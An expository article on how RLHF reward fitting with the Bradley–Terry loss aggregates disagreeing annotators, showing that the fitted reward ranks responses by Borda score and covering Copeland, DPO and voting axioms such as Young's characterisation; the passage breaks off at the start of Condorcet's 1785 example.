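# Aggregating annotator preferences into one reward: the properties of Borda's rule and other voting rules

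## Annotators, comparisons and voting rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of responses, a statistical model turns their comparisons into numerical scores, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring responses. Annotators often disagree about which of two responses is better, yet each response gets a single score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group with differing preferences can reach one decision, has addressed the same problem in elections since the eighteenth century. Its results bear on RLHF because a response's score, like an election result, is computed from many people's preferences.

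### From comparisons to a policy

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. A developer takes a prompt and samples responses to it from an existing model. An annotator sees two of them and marks the better one. (Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses, then usually split it into pairs.) The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a number, so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the probability distribution from which the trained model samples its responses, to achieve a high expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base policy it started from.

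For a fixed prompt, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z. If 70 out of 100 annotators prefer y and nobody is indifferent, then P(y ≻ z) = 0.7 and P(z ≻ y) = 0.3. Developers have to estimate these shares from a sample of labels, and can do so only for the pairs that annotators saw.

To get from shares to rewards, most pipelines rely on the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that

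P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ converts a gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Write y⁺ for the preferred response in a labelled pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. Fitting then means choosing the reward function r that minimises the loss

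L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)),

with the sum running over all labelled pairs. A term is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it keeps growing as the scores move apart in the wrong order. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the probability of the observed labels under the model.

When there are only two responses, y and z, and a share p of the labels favours y, the derivative of the loss is zero exactly where σ(r(y) − r(z)) = p. The fitted gap r(y) − r(z) is therefore log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.85 for p = 0.7.

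### Noise around one truth, or different values

What does a gap of 0.85 mean? That depends on why 30% of the labels went the other way. Imagine three groups of 100 annotators:

- In an error-prone group, everyone at bottom prefers y, but each person slips and marks z on 30% of occasions.
- In a divided group, 70 people firmly prefer y and 30 firmly prefer z.
- In a half-indifferent group, 40 people prefer y, while the other 60 see no difference and toss a coin because the form makes them choose.

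All three groups produce labels that favour y about 70% of the time. The loss and the fitted reward are the same for all of them.

The usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model fits the error-prone group: there is one true reward, the minority labels are mistakes, and more data brings the estimate closer to that reward. The divided group has no single true reward. More labels only estimate the 70–30 split more precisely, and the fitted reward is a compromise between two sets of people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They argue that maximum-likelihood fitting belongs to a tradition in which people make noisy estimates of a common ground truth, whereas questions of alignment involve legitimate differences rooted in values and priorities.

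Asking the same annotators the same question twice would help to separate those with firm views, who would repeat their answers, from those choosing at random, who often would not. But standard reward fitting pools the labels without tracking who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, meaning that it affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students. Hidden context can also arise when similar people judge by different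 criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to a public Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. Once a developer merges the two parts, the data no longer show which criterion was behind each label, and labels based on one criterion in effect count as votes against labels based on the other.

Treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. It is still the norm, since most RLHF methods assume a single underlying reward function, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). One refinement, reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds a parameter for how closely an annotator's choices track the common reward. This separates careful annotators from careless ones, but as long as the parameter is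 positive, the model still assumes that everyone leans towards the same ordering, so it can't represent the 30 dissenters in the divided group.

There is good evidence that such dissenters exist. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites the PRISM dataset, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries proved subjective and dependent on context. It is harder to say how much of the disagreement in any particular dataset is persistent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses that question before choosing an aggregation rule, and separates persistent differences between people from ties that a forced choice conceals. The distinction makes no difference to the fitted reward, because the loss combines conflicting labels into one order whatever the cause of the conflict.

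### Profiles, rules and axioms

In voting theory, a profile is the collection of all annotators' rankings of the responses. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a result, which may be a winner, a collective ranking or a probability distribution. An axiom is a precisely stated property that we might require a rule to satisfy on every profile. For example, unanimity is an undemanding axiom that requires the rule to rank y above z if every annotator prefers y to z.

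The majority margin of y over z is the number of annotators who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. In shares, it is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority vote. There may not be one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 annotators and three responses in which no Condorcet winner exists.

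| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

Here 12 of the 23 annotators prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each annotator's ranking is consistent.

Three reasonable voting rules each pick a different winner from these same preferences. The Borda count gives a response 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places, which is C with 6, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs works through the majorities from strongest to weakest, discards the narrowest one in the circle, A over B, and ranks the responses B, C, A.

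### What a rule needs to know

These rules also differ in how much of the profile they use, and this determines which ones a developer could run on comparison data. The voting theorist Peter Fishburn introduced the standard classification in 1977.

C1 rules need only the direction of each majority. Copeland's rule is a C1 rule that orders responses by the number of majority contests they win. On the profile above, it gives a three-way tie because each response wins one contest and loses one.

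C2 rules need the size of each majority, given as pairwise counts or shares. Borda and ranked pairs are both C2 rules. Borda qualifies because its points can be computed from pairwise counts as well as from positions in a ranking. The 25 points of C, for example, are the 10 annotators who prefer it to B plus the 15 who prefer it to A. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, separate out a narrower class of rules that need only the margins. The difference is small, but a margin of 2 votes could be 2 against 0 or 4 against 2, so a raw margin doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous, while a share of 1 does.

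Other rules need the rankings themselves, including plurality, which counts first places, and instant runoff. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a Democrat D, a moderate Republican M and a more extreme Republican R, who could equally be three responses. The columns below show two profiles in percentages.

| Ranking, best first | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D, M, R | 40 | 37 |
| D, R, M | 0 | 3 |
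| R, M, D | 32 | 29 |
| M, R, D | 28 | 31 |

Both profiles have the same pairwise shares. M beats D by 60 to 40 and R by 68 to 32, which makes M the Condorcet winner, and R beats D by 60 to 40. Under instant runoff, M has the fewest first places in Profile 1 and drops out, and R then wins, whereas in Profile 2 R drops out and M wins. Pairwise shares alone therefore don't determine the instant-runoff winner.

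Pooled comparison labels are C2 information. A developer can use them to estimate P(y ≻ z), which is enough to apply any C2 rule and therefore any C1 rule. They do not show whether the person who put y above z also put z above some third response, so the developer cannot apply plurality or instant runoff without collecting each annotator's ranking and keeping it whole. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent pipelines replace the labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, which leaves only C1 information. If a pair has just one label, that label is treated as the majority's verdict.

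### How reward learning differs from an election

An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks all of them. In reward learning, the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited, and annotators see a sample generated by a model. Each annotator labels a few pairs from that sample, although 100 responses contain 4,950 pairs. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs and that different pools of annotators may label different pairs. Either of these changes the voting rule in effect.

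Elections and reward models also differ in purpose, since an election only has to pick a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no annotator saw. According to Halpern and colleagues, it must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population of users. Developers achieve this by using shared parameters to score all responses, so the reward for one response cannot change independently of the others.

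Users interact with the policy trained on the reward model, and that policy may not have good aggregation properties even if the reward does. Strong optimisation can turn a slight difference in reward into a large difference in how often the policy gives each response, so a small aggregation error in the reward may have a large effect on the answers users see.

### How far voting theory carries over

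Conitzer and colleagues argue for using social choice theory in a position paper that draws on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They start from the point that every RLHF project decides, deliberately or not, who gives feedback, by what criteria, and how to combine the judgements. Developers have tended to recruit annotators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from work on representative citizens' assemblies to choose them. They expect that making these decisions deliberately will lead to fairer systems, more accurate feedback and wider public acceptance.

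They also propose changes to the pipeline. In one, a jury of annotators ranks the same set of responses, an explicit voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. This would provide the full rankings missing from ordinary comparison data, but developers would have to pay several people for what one does now. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a simulated, representative population. The votes could also come from ethical principles instead of people, as in constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares responses by applying a written list of principles.

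The argument from accuracy rests on research about voting on questions of fact, where combining many judgements can cancel out individual errors. It therefore applies when annotators disagree because they make mistakes, but gives little support when their values differ. For disputes over values, the case has to rest on fairness and acceptance, for which Conitzer and colleagues offer reasons but no experiments. They are also selective about which voting axioms to adopt. Anonymity, the axiom that all voters count alike, is standard in democratic elections, but a developer might have good grounds to give experienced annotators more weight.

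Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, agree that RLHF research has concentrated on generalisation and neglected aggregation, but they are more cautious about applying social choice axioms to RLHF. An axiom for reward learning has to apply to scores instead of winners, and has to distinguish the responses and annotators in the training data from those outside it. Some classical axioms do not transfer. For example, the requirement that a candidate ranked first by a majority should win has no clear counterpart when the aim is not to pick a winner. Resistance to strategic voting also seems less pressing to them when there are so many alternatives.

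They rewrite other conditions. Their version of unanimity says that if every annotator's own reward for one response exceeds that for another by more than some margin ε, the learned reward must do so as well, even for responses that nobody labelled. Their version of the Condorcet condition replaces the majority with an average over annotators' rewards, which changes its meaning. Suppose 51 annotators prefer y by 0.1 each and 49 prefer z by 1 each. The majority favours y, but the average favours z. The rewritten condition therefore takes a different position in a long-standing debate, because it follows total strength of preference instead of majority rule.

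Dai and Fleisig say that which axioms are worth having depends on the decision, and they do not conclude that the impossibility theorems of voting theory make the project hopeless. Deciding how best to explain a maths problem, for example, may call for a different rule from deciding how best to discuss a conspiracy theory.

Much of the theory avoids their objections by temporarily setting generalisation aside. It fixes one prompt and a finite set of responses, takes P(y ≻ z) as known for every pair, and lets each response have whatever reward minimises the loss. No deployed system works under these conditions, but they isolate aggregation, and the fitted reward then ranks the responses by their Borda scores.

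## Why a reward fitted to comparisons ranks responses by Borda score

With m responses, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. The running example has five annotators and three responses, R, G and B.

| Ranking, best first | Annotators |
|---|---|
| R, G, B | 2 |
| B, R, G | 3 |

R earns 2 points from each of the first two annotators and 1 from each of the other three, for a total of 7. B earns 6 and G earns 2, so the Borda order is R, B, G.

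### The same order from pairs

Pairwise counts give the same points, because a response earns one point from an annotator for every response that the annotator places below it. With n annotators,

Borda count of y = n × Σ P(y ≻ z), summed over all z other than y.

In the example, P(R ≻ G) = 1, P(R ≻ B) = 0.4 and P(B ≻ G) = 0.6. R's Borda count is therefore 5 × (1 + 0.4) = 7, as before.

Jean-Charles de Borda proved in his memoir of 1784 that his points rank candidates in the same order as their total votes in pairwise contests. Barnett (2020) translates and explains the proof in *The French Connection*. Borda took 21 voters and three candidates, and gave 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The candidates' totals were 37, 42 and 47. Their total votes in pairwise contests were 16, 21 and 26, each 21 less, because a last place earned one point from each voter instead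 of none. Borda preferred ranked ballots in practice, since holding a separate election for every pair is awkward when there are many candidates. RLHF developers usually collect pairwise comparisons instead. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that picking the better of two answers is easier for a person than ranking many.

Majority margins are also enough to compute Borda scores. With n annotators and m responses, *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives a response's score as half the sum of its margins plus n(m − 1)/2. R has margins of +5 over G and −1 over B, so its score is 4/2 + 5 = 7.

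To carry the idea over to reward learning, let D be the comparison distribution, from which the responses shown to annotators come. The Borda score of y is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to a random response from D:

Borda(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], with z drawn from D.

If the draw is y itself, the comparison counts as a tie, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. When D gives all m responses equal weight, the score is (count/n + 1/2)/m, which is about 0.63 for R, 0.57 for B and 0.30 for G. The score ranks the responses in the same order as the count, because adding a constant and dividing by positive constants don't change the order.

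Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the equal-weight score of y is also y's average percentile across the annotators' individual rankings. Two annotators with the same ranking therefore contribute the same amount to the score, even if one finds R slightly better than G and the other finds it vastly better.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns one prompt with a finite set of responses, unlimited labels and a free reward for each response. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from D, the reward-fitting loss, averaged over pairs, is

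L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The theorem, as Halpern and colleagues state it, is that if a finite reward function r minimises this loss, then for any two responses that D can produce,

r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, but the theorem holds even if annotators do not behave as the model describes. They may have fixed rankings that conflict with one another, as in the example.

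The proof begins with a single pair. Write t for the gap r(y) − r(z) and p for P(y ≻ z). The pair enters the average in both orders, so its contribution is D(y)D(z) times

−p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log σ(−t).

The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and that of log σ(−t) is −σ(t). The derivative of the whole expression is therefore −p(1 − σ(t)) + (1 − p)σ(t), which simplifies to σ(t) − p. This is the share the model predicts minus the share observed in the annotators' comparisons.

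Adding up these terms over all the opponents of y gives the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y):

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) × E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum this is zero for every y. Since D(y) is positive, the expectation has to vanish, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the observed rate at which y beats a random opponent, and the right side is the rate the fitted rewards predict.

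Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))] be the predicted win rate of a response with reward t. The same f applies to every response because the average includes every z, even y itself, and f is strictly increasing because σ is. The previous equation becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The equation in the middle of the proof is stronger than the theorem because it determines the rewards themselves as well as their order. Procaccia and colleagues make this point about what they call the average win rate, and compare the fit to a statistical estimator that matches one moment per response. The m rewards satisfy m equations, but one equation is redundant because the win rates have a fixed sum, so the rewards are determined only up to a constant added to all of them.

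### Solving the example

Set r(G) = 0 and let the developer compare all pairs equally often. Self-comparisons cancel, since σ(0) = 1/2, and two equations remain:

σ(r(R)) + σ(r(R) − r(B)) = 1.4

σ(r(B)) + σ(r(B) − r(R)) = 1.2

The solution is r(R) ≈ 1.546 and r(B) ≈ 1.241. It predicts the following shares.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| R over B | 0.400 | 0.576 |
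| B over G | 0.600 | 0.776 |

R's average win rate against the other two is (0.824 + 0.576)/2 = 0.70 in the fitted model and (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70 in the data. B's is 0.60 and G's is 0.20 in both.

So the model matches every response's average win rate but mispredicts every pair by 0.176. A developer who checked only the averages would miss these errors. The fit understates how often annotators prefer R to G, G to B, and B to R. With three responses, this circular pattern is the only way for the errors to cancel at each response. Between R and B, the error reverses the majority preference: three of the five annotators prefer B, but the model predicts that 58% of choices will go to R.

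### From chess tournaments to hidden context

Ernst Zermelo published the mathematics in 1929, long before reward models, in a paper that later appeared in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). The paper opens with chess tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often and the number of games won determines the ranking. Counting wins this way is the pairwise form of the Borda count, with players in place of responses.

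Zermelo gave each player a positive strength s and assumed that y beats z with probability s(y)/(s(y) + s(z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward as the logarithm of the strength. In the running example the strengths are about 4.69 for R, 3.46 for B and 1 for G. To find such numbers, he started from a guess and repeatedly replaced each strength by

W(y) / Σ C(y, z)/(s(y) + s(z)),

where W(y) is the number of comparisons y has won, C(y, z) is the number between y and z, and the sum runs over the other responses. On the example, W is the Borda count, so the numerators are 7, 6 and 2, and every C is 5. Starting from strengths of 1, the first round gives 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, which are the Borda counts divided by five. The second gives about 1.49, 1.19 and 0.34. Further rounds change the ratios but keep the order, and they settle at the values above after rescaling. According to *On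 Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling* (2023), Zermelo proved that the procedure converges to the unique maximum-likelihood estimate, and Lester Ford gave an independent proof for a cyclic version in 1957. It can be slow, and *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) studies a variant that may be more efficient.

Few people noticed Zermelo's paper at the time. According to Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, half of it deals with splitting tournaments into groups of players for which the optimisation works, and the other half with computing the answer. Glickman also describes the field as mostly dormant for some 25 years afterwards. Bradley and Terry developed the model independently in 1952. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* records that they recommended comparing items by the logarithms of their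 strengths. According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians learned of Zermelo's priority only in the mid-1960s, through the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser.

Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation through Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford to two later papers. All of these works assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the theorem above. Siththaranjan and colleagues then stated the result for labels with hidden context, taking P(y ≻ z) as an average over that context. Their proof also covers a loss with an L2 penalty. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof without the penalty.

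Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result on synthetic data. The alternatives were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility was a. From 0.8 upwards, half of the population had utility 2a and the other half had 0, so the average utility was still a. But the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at a = 0.8, because half of the population ranks the alternatives from that point upwards at the bottom. The reward they fitted in the standard way closely followed the Borda score and departed from the average utility.

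### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires the probability of comparing y with z to be D(y)D(z), which holds when both responses are sampled independently from one model. D need not be uniform, but if it isn't, the reward ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, and the order can depend on which responses the developer samples.

Leaving out some pairs does more damage. Suppose the developer in the running example never asks about R and G. Rewards of 0 for R, 0.405 for B and 0 for G exactly fit the remaining shares, which are 0.4 for R over B and 0.6 for B over G. R now ties with G, although all five annotators prefer R to G. The win-rate equation still holds for the comparisons that took place, but the set of opponents now depends on the response, so a single function f no longer links win rates to rewards.

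The fitted order also doesn't have to follow the win rates when the data are incomplete. If 90% prefer X to Y and 60% prefer Y to Z, and nobody compares X with Z, then Y has an average win rate of 0.35 and Z has 0.40. The fitted reward still puts Y above Z by 0.405, because the fit adjusts for Y having faced X, a stronger opponent than Z faced. This adjustment makes sense for a chess league with an uneven schedule, but it means that a reward model fitted to incomplete data may not be applying Borda's rule.

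The theorem also needs a finite minimiser. Suppose we draw an arrow from y to z whenever an annotator prefers y to z in at least one label. Ford showed that a finite fit exists, and is unique up to a constant, exactly when we can get from every response to every other by following arrows. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) calls this condition strong connection. The running example meets it, even though all its annotators prefer R to G, because arrows lead from R to G, from G to B and from B back to R. If only the two annotators who rank R, G, B had taken part, no arrow would lead back to R. The loss would keep falling as R's reward rose, and *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) confirms that the likelihood then has no maximum.

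If each response had its own free reward, this failure would be routine in RLHF. A prompt with one labelled pair always fails the test because the losing response has never won. Real training produces finite rewards because developers stop it early, add penalties, or share parameters between responses. In the ranking literature, Conner and Grant (2000) proposed a remedy that adds a tiny fraction of a win in each direction to every pair. They proved that the resulting ranking matches the original wherever the original exists.

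The third assumption, that each response has its own free reward, fails when rewards share parameters. Fitting can then no longer set every derivative in the proof to zero separately. It matches observed and predicted win rates only in certain combinations, so the rewards may no longer rank responses by Borda score.

The proof depends more on the logistic function than on unlimited data. If every pair has the same number of labels and a finite fit exists, the fitted rewards rank responses by their wins in that dataset, however small it is. More labels only bring the shares of wins closer to the population's. If the logistic function were replaced with the normal curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in 1927, each difference between predicted and observed shares would be weighted by an amount that depends on the reward gap, so the predicted and observed average win rates would not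 generally match.

### Fitting to majority labels

Replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice turns every share into 1 or 0, or 1/2 for a tie. The proof still applies, but with equal weights the Borda score now depends only on how many majority contests a response wins or ties. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by Copeland's rule, as Halpern and colleagues note.

In the running example, B wins two contests, R wins one and G wins none. The order changes from R, B, G to B, R, G, although the annotators' preferences are the same. No finite fit exists here because B never loses, but adding a small L2 penalty produces finite rewards in that order. On the profile of 23 annotators with a majority cycle, a finite fit exists and gives all three responses the same reward, whereas fitting the original shares ranks C first.

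When each label is a majority vote, the number of annotators voting can change which response earns the highest reward. Suppose a large population is split two to three, as in the example, and the developer draws a fresh set of annotators each time a pair comes up. With one annotator, the expected label equals the population share, so the responses keep their Borda order. With three, the majority favours R over B about 35% of the time. R's two win rates then add up to 1.35 and B's to 1.30, so R remains first. With five, the majority favours R over B only 32% of the time, and the sums become 1.32 for R and 1.37 for B, which puts B first.

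### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The theorem still applies because DPO uses the same loss.

In ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π_base is the base policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

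r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward. The constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between rewards, and training adjusts π directly. If the policy can take any form and the base policy gives every response some probability, each reward function corresponds, up to an additive constant, to exactly one policy. Minimising the loss over policies is then the same as minimising it over rewards, so the theorem applies to β log(π(y)/π_base(y)). Responses with higher Borda scores therefore have higher ratios π(y)/π_base(y).

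These ratios follow the Borda order, but the probabilities themselves may not. Suppose the base policy gives R 10%, B 30% and G 60%, and β = 1. With the rewards found above, the trained policy gives R about 22%, B 49% and G 28%. R's probability has more than doubled, B's has grown by a factor of 1.6 and G's has fallen by about half, which is the Borda order, but R is still the least likely answer. With β = 0.1, R's share rises to 88%, even though its reward is only 0.31 above B's. As the penalty goes to zero, the reward-based pipeline puts all its probability on the Borda winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the maximal Borda rule.

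*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every direct-alignment objective defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers chose one. For DPO, the rule is subject to the same conditions as before. If annotators never prefer a response to any of its rivals, the loss has no finite minimiser and training pushes that response's probability towards zero. A larger β does not prevent this, because β only rescales the implied reward in DPO.

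## What Borda's rule guarantees, and where it overrides a majority

Borda's rule scores a response by taking the share of annotators who prefer it to each other response and averaging those shares. Most of the rule's good properties follow from this averaging, and so does its best-known fault, which is that a response can lose even though a majority prefers it to every other response.

### Equal treatment and unanimity

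Borda's rule is anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two annotators exchange rankings. This is because the rule uses only the number of people who prefer each response to each of the others. Real datasets can undermine this equal treatment, since an annotator who labels a thousand pairs has more influence than one who labels ten.

The rule is also neutral, meaning that if every annotator swaps two responses in their ranking, those responses swap places in the result. Neutrality requires a comparison distribution D that gives all responses equal weight. In the running example, two annotators rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. R's score exceeds B's by 0.5 × D(G) − 0.1, so R comes first if G makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and B does if it makes up less.

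Anonymity and neutrality together sometimes force a tie. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, held by different people, so no response can finish ahead of the others.

For unanimity, suppose that every annotator ranks y above z and that each person's preferences are transitive. Anyone who prefers z to a third response x must then also prefer y to x, so P(y ≻ x) is at least P(z ≻ x). The comparisons between y and z give y a further advantage, and averaging over all opponents gives

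Borda(y) − Borda(z) ≥ (D(y) + D(z))/2.

The right side is positive whenever D can produce either response, so y ranks above z. In the running example, all five annotators prefer R to G. With equal weights, their scores of 0.63 and 0.30 differ by exactly the guaranteed minimum of 1/3, because R and G do equally well against B.

The proof of unanimity fails if annotators' preferences are not transitive. If everyone prefers y to z, z to both w and x, and both w and x to y, then y wins one contest and z wins two, so z ranks above y even though everyone prefers y. Annotators who label separate pairs can easily produce such cycles. A reward model that shares parameters between responses can violate unanimity even when every annotator's preferences are transitive.

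### More support and more annotators

Borda's rule is monotonic, which means that moving a response up in someone's ranking never hurts it. A response that moves up one place gains a point, and the response it passes loses one. Some well-known rules lack this property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 17 voters.

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
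|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 |

Under instant runoff, C drops out and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to first place, B drops out instead and C beats A by 9 to 8, so the extra support makes A lose. The Borda count elects A both times, and A's lead over B grows from one point to five.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a stronger property for fitted rewards. Adding labels in which y beats z never lowers the reward of y, or raises the reward of z, relative to any other response. This holds for the Bradley–Terry model and a large class of similar models, however unevenly the comparisons are spread across pairs. The extra labels may still change the order of two other responses.

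Reinforcement concerns merging two groups of annotators. If both groups choose y, their union must choose it too. With n₁ annotators in one group and n₂ in the other, and the same comparison distribution for both,

Borda(y) = (n₁ Borda₁(y) + n₂ Borda₂(y))/(n₁ + n₂).

A response with the highest score in each group therefore has the highest score overall. The same equation shows that no annotator can get a better result by abstaining. An annotator who prefers y to z always adds more to y's count than to z's, so voting can't turn a win for y into a win for z.

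### Responses that win or lose every contest

Borda's rule never elects a Condorcet loser, which is a response that loses a majority vote against each of the others. If we draw two responses independently from D and ask a random annotator to choose, the first wins with probability 1/2 by symmetry, so the average Borda score, weighted by D, is 1/2. A Condorcet loser has a share below 1/2 against every opponent and 1/2 against itself, so its score is below average and some other response scores higher. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner scores above average, so it never finishes last.

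Zwicker's *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (2016) uses the margin form of the Borda score, which gives the same result because the margins of all responses add up to zero.

Plurality has no such protection. In the example from Borda's 1784 memoir, 8 of the 21 voters ranked A first, the most for any candidate, but the other 13 ranked A last. A wins under plurality even though it loses to each rival 13 to 8 head-to-head, while Borda's rule ranks A last.

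### Young's characterisation

Many rules have some of these properties. In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that four conditions together single out Borda's rule. They apply to rules that choose one or more winners from any number of rankings and treat annotators alike:

- Neutrality: the rule treats responses alike.
- Reinforcement: if two groups have winners in common, the winners for their union are exactly those common winners.
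- Faithfulness: if there is only one annotator, that person's first choice wins.
- Cancellation: if every pair is tied, all responses win.

Cancellation rules out plurality. If one annotator ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every pair is tied, but plurality excludes B because neither annotator ranks it first. Reinforcement rules out Copeland, which satisfies the other three conditions. Without neutrality, Borda scores with unequal weights would also qualify.

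With three responses, most of the proof is short. A profile is balanced if every pair of responses is tied. By cancellation and reinforcement, adding a balanced profile to another profile never changes the winners. Suppose two profiles P and Q have the same majority margins, and let Q′ be Q with every ranking reversed. Both P + Q′ and Q + Q′ are balanced, so P + Q + Q′ has the same winners as P and the same winners as Q. P and Q therefore have the same winners, which means that the winners depend only on the margins.

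Neutrality makes the cycle of rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B a three-way tie, so adding such a cycle doesn't change the winners. That leaves only each response's total margin over the others, which determines its Borda score. Faithfulness ensures that the highest totals win rather than the lowest.

Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, prove a similar theorem for rules that return a ranking. They replace faithfulness with monotonicity and do not require individual preferences to be transitive, so their version better fits comparison labels. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, instead characterises the rule by weakening Arrow's independence condition.

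### Majorities that lose

None of Young's conditions says that a majority should get its way. Three common axioms do:

- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of the annotators rank first must come first.
- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner must come first.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking.

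Condorcet consistency implies majority consistency, because a response that most people rank first beats every other response. Pairwise majority consistency does not imply Condorcet consistency. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a counterexample in which one response beats three others that form a majority cycle. Because of the cycle, the majority preferences do not form a ranking, so pairwise majority consistency allows any result, but Condorcet consistency still requires the response that beats the other three to win.

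Borda's rule violates all three axioms in the running example. B is the first choice of three of the five annotators and beats both R and G head-to-head, and the majority ranking is B, R, G. But R wins under Borda's rule, with 7 points to B's 6. The three annotators who prefer B put R directly below it, so each gives B a one-point lead over R. The other two put R first and B last, so each gives R a two-point lead over B.

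Much larger majorities can lose in the same way. Suppose a share p of the annotators rank y first. With m responses, each of them gives y at least one point more than z, and each of the others gives z at most m − 1 points more than y. So y is certain to beat z only if p exceeds (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two-thirds for three responses, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. A majority close to the threshold loses only if its members all put z second and everyone else puts z first and y last.

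Could a different points system fix this? Condorcet answered in 1785 with an example of 81 voters.

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

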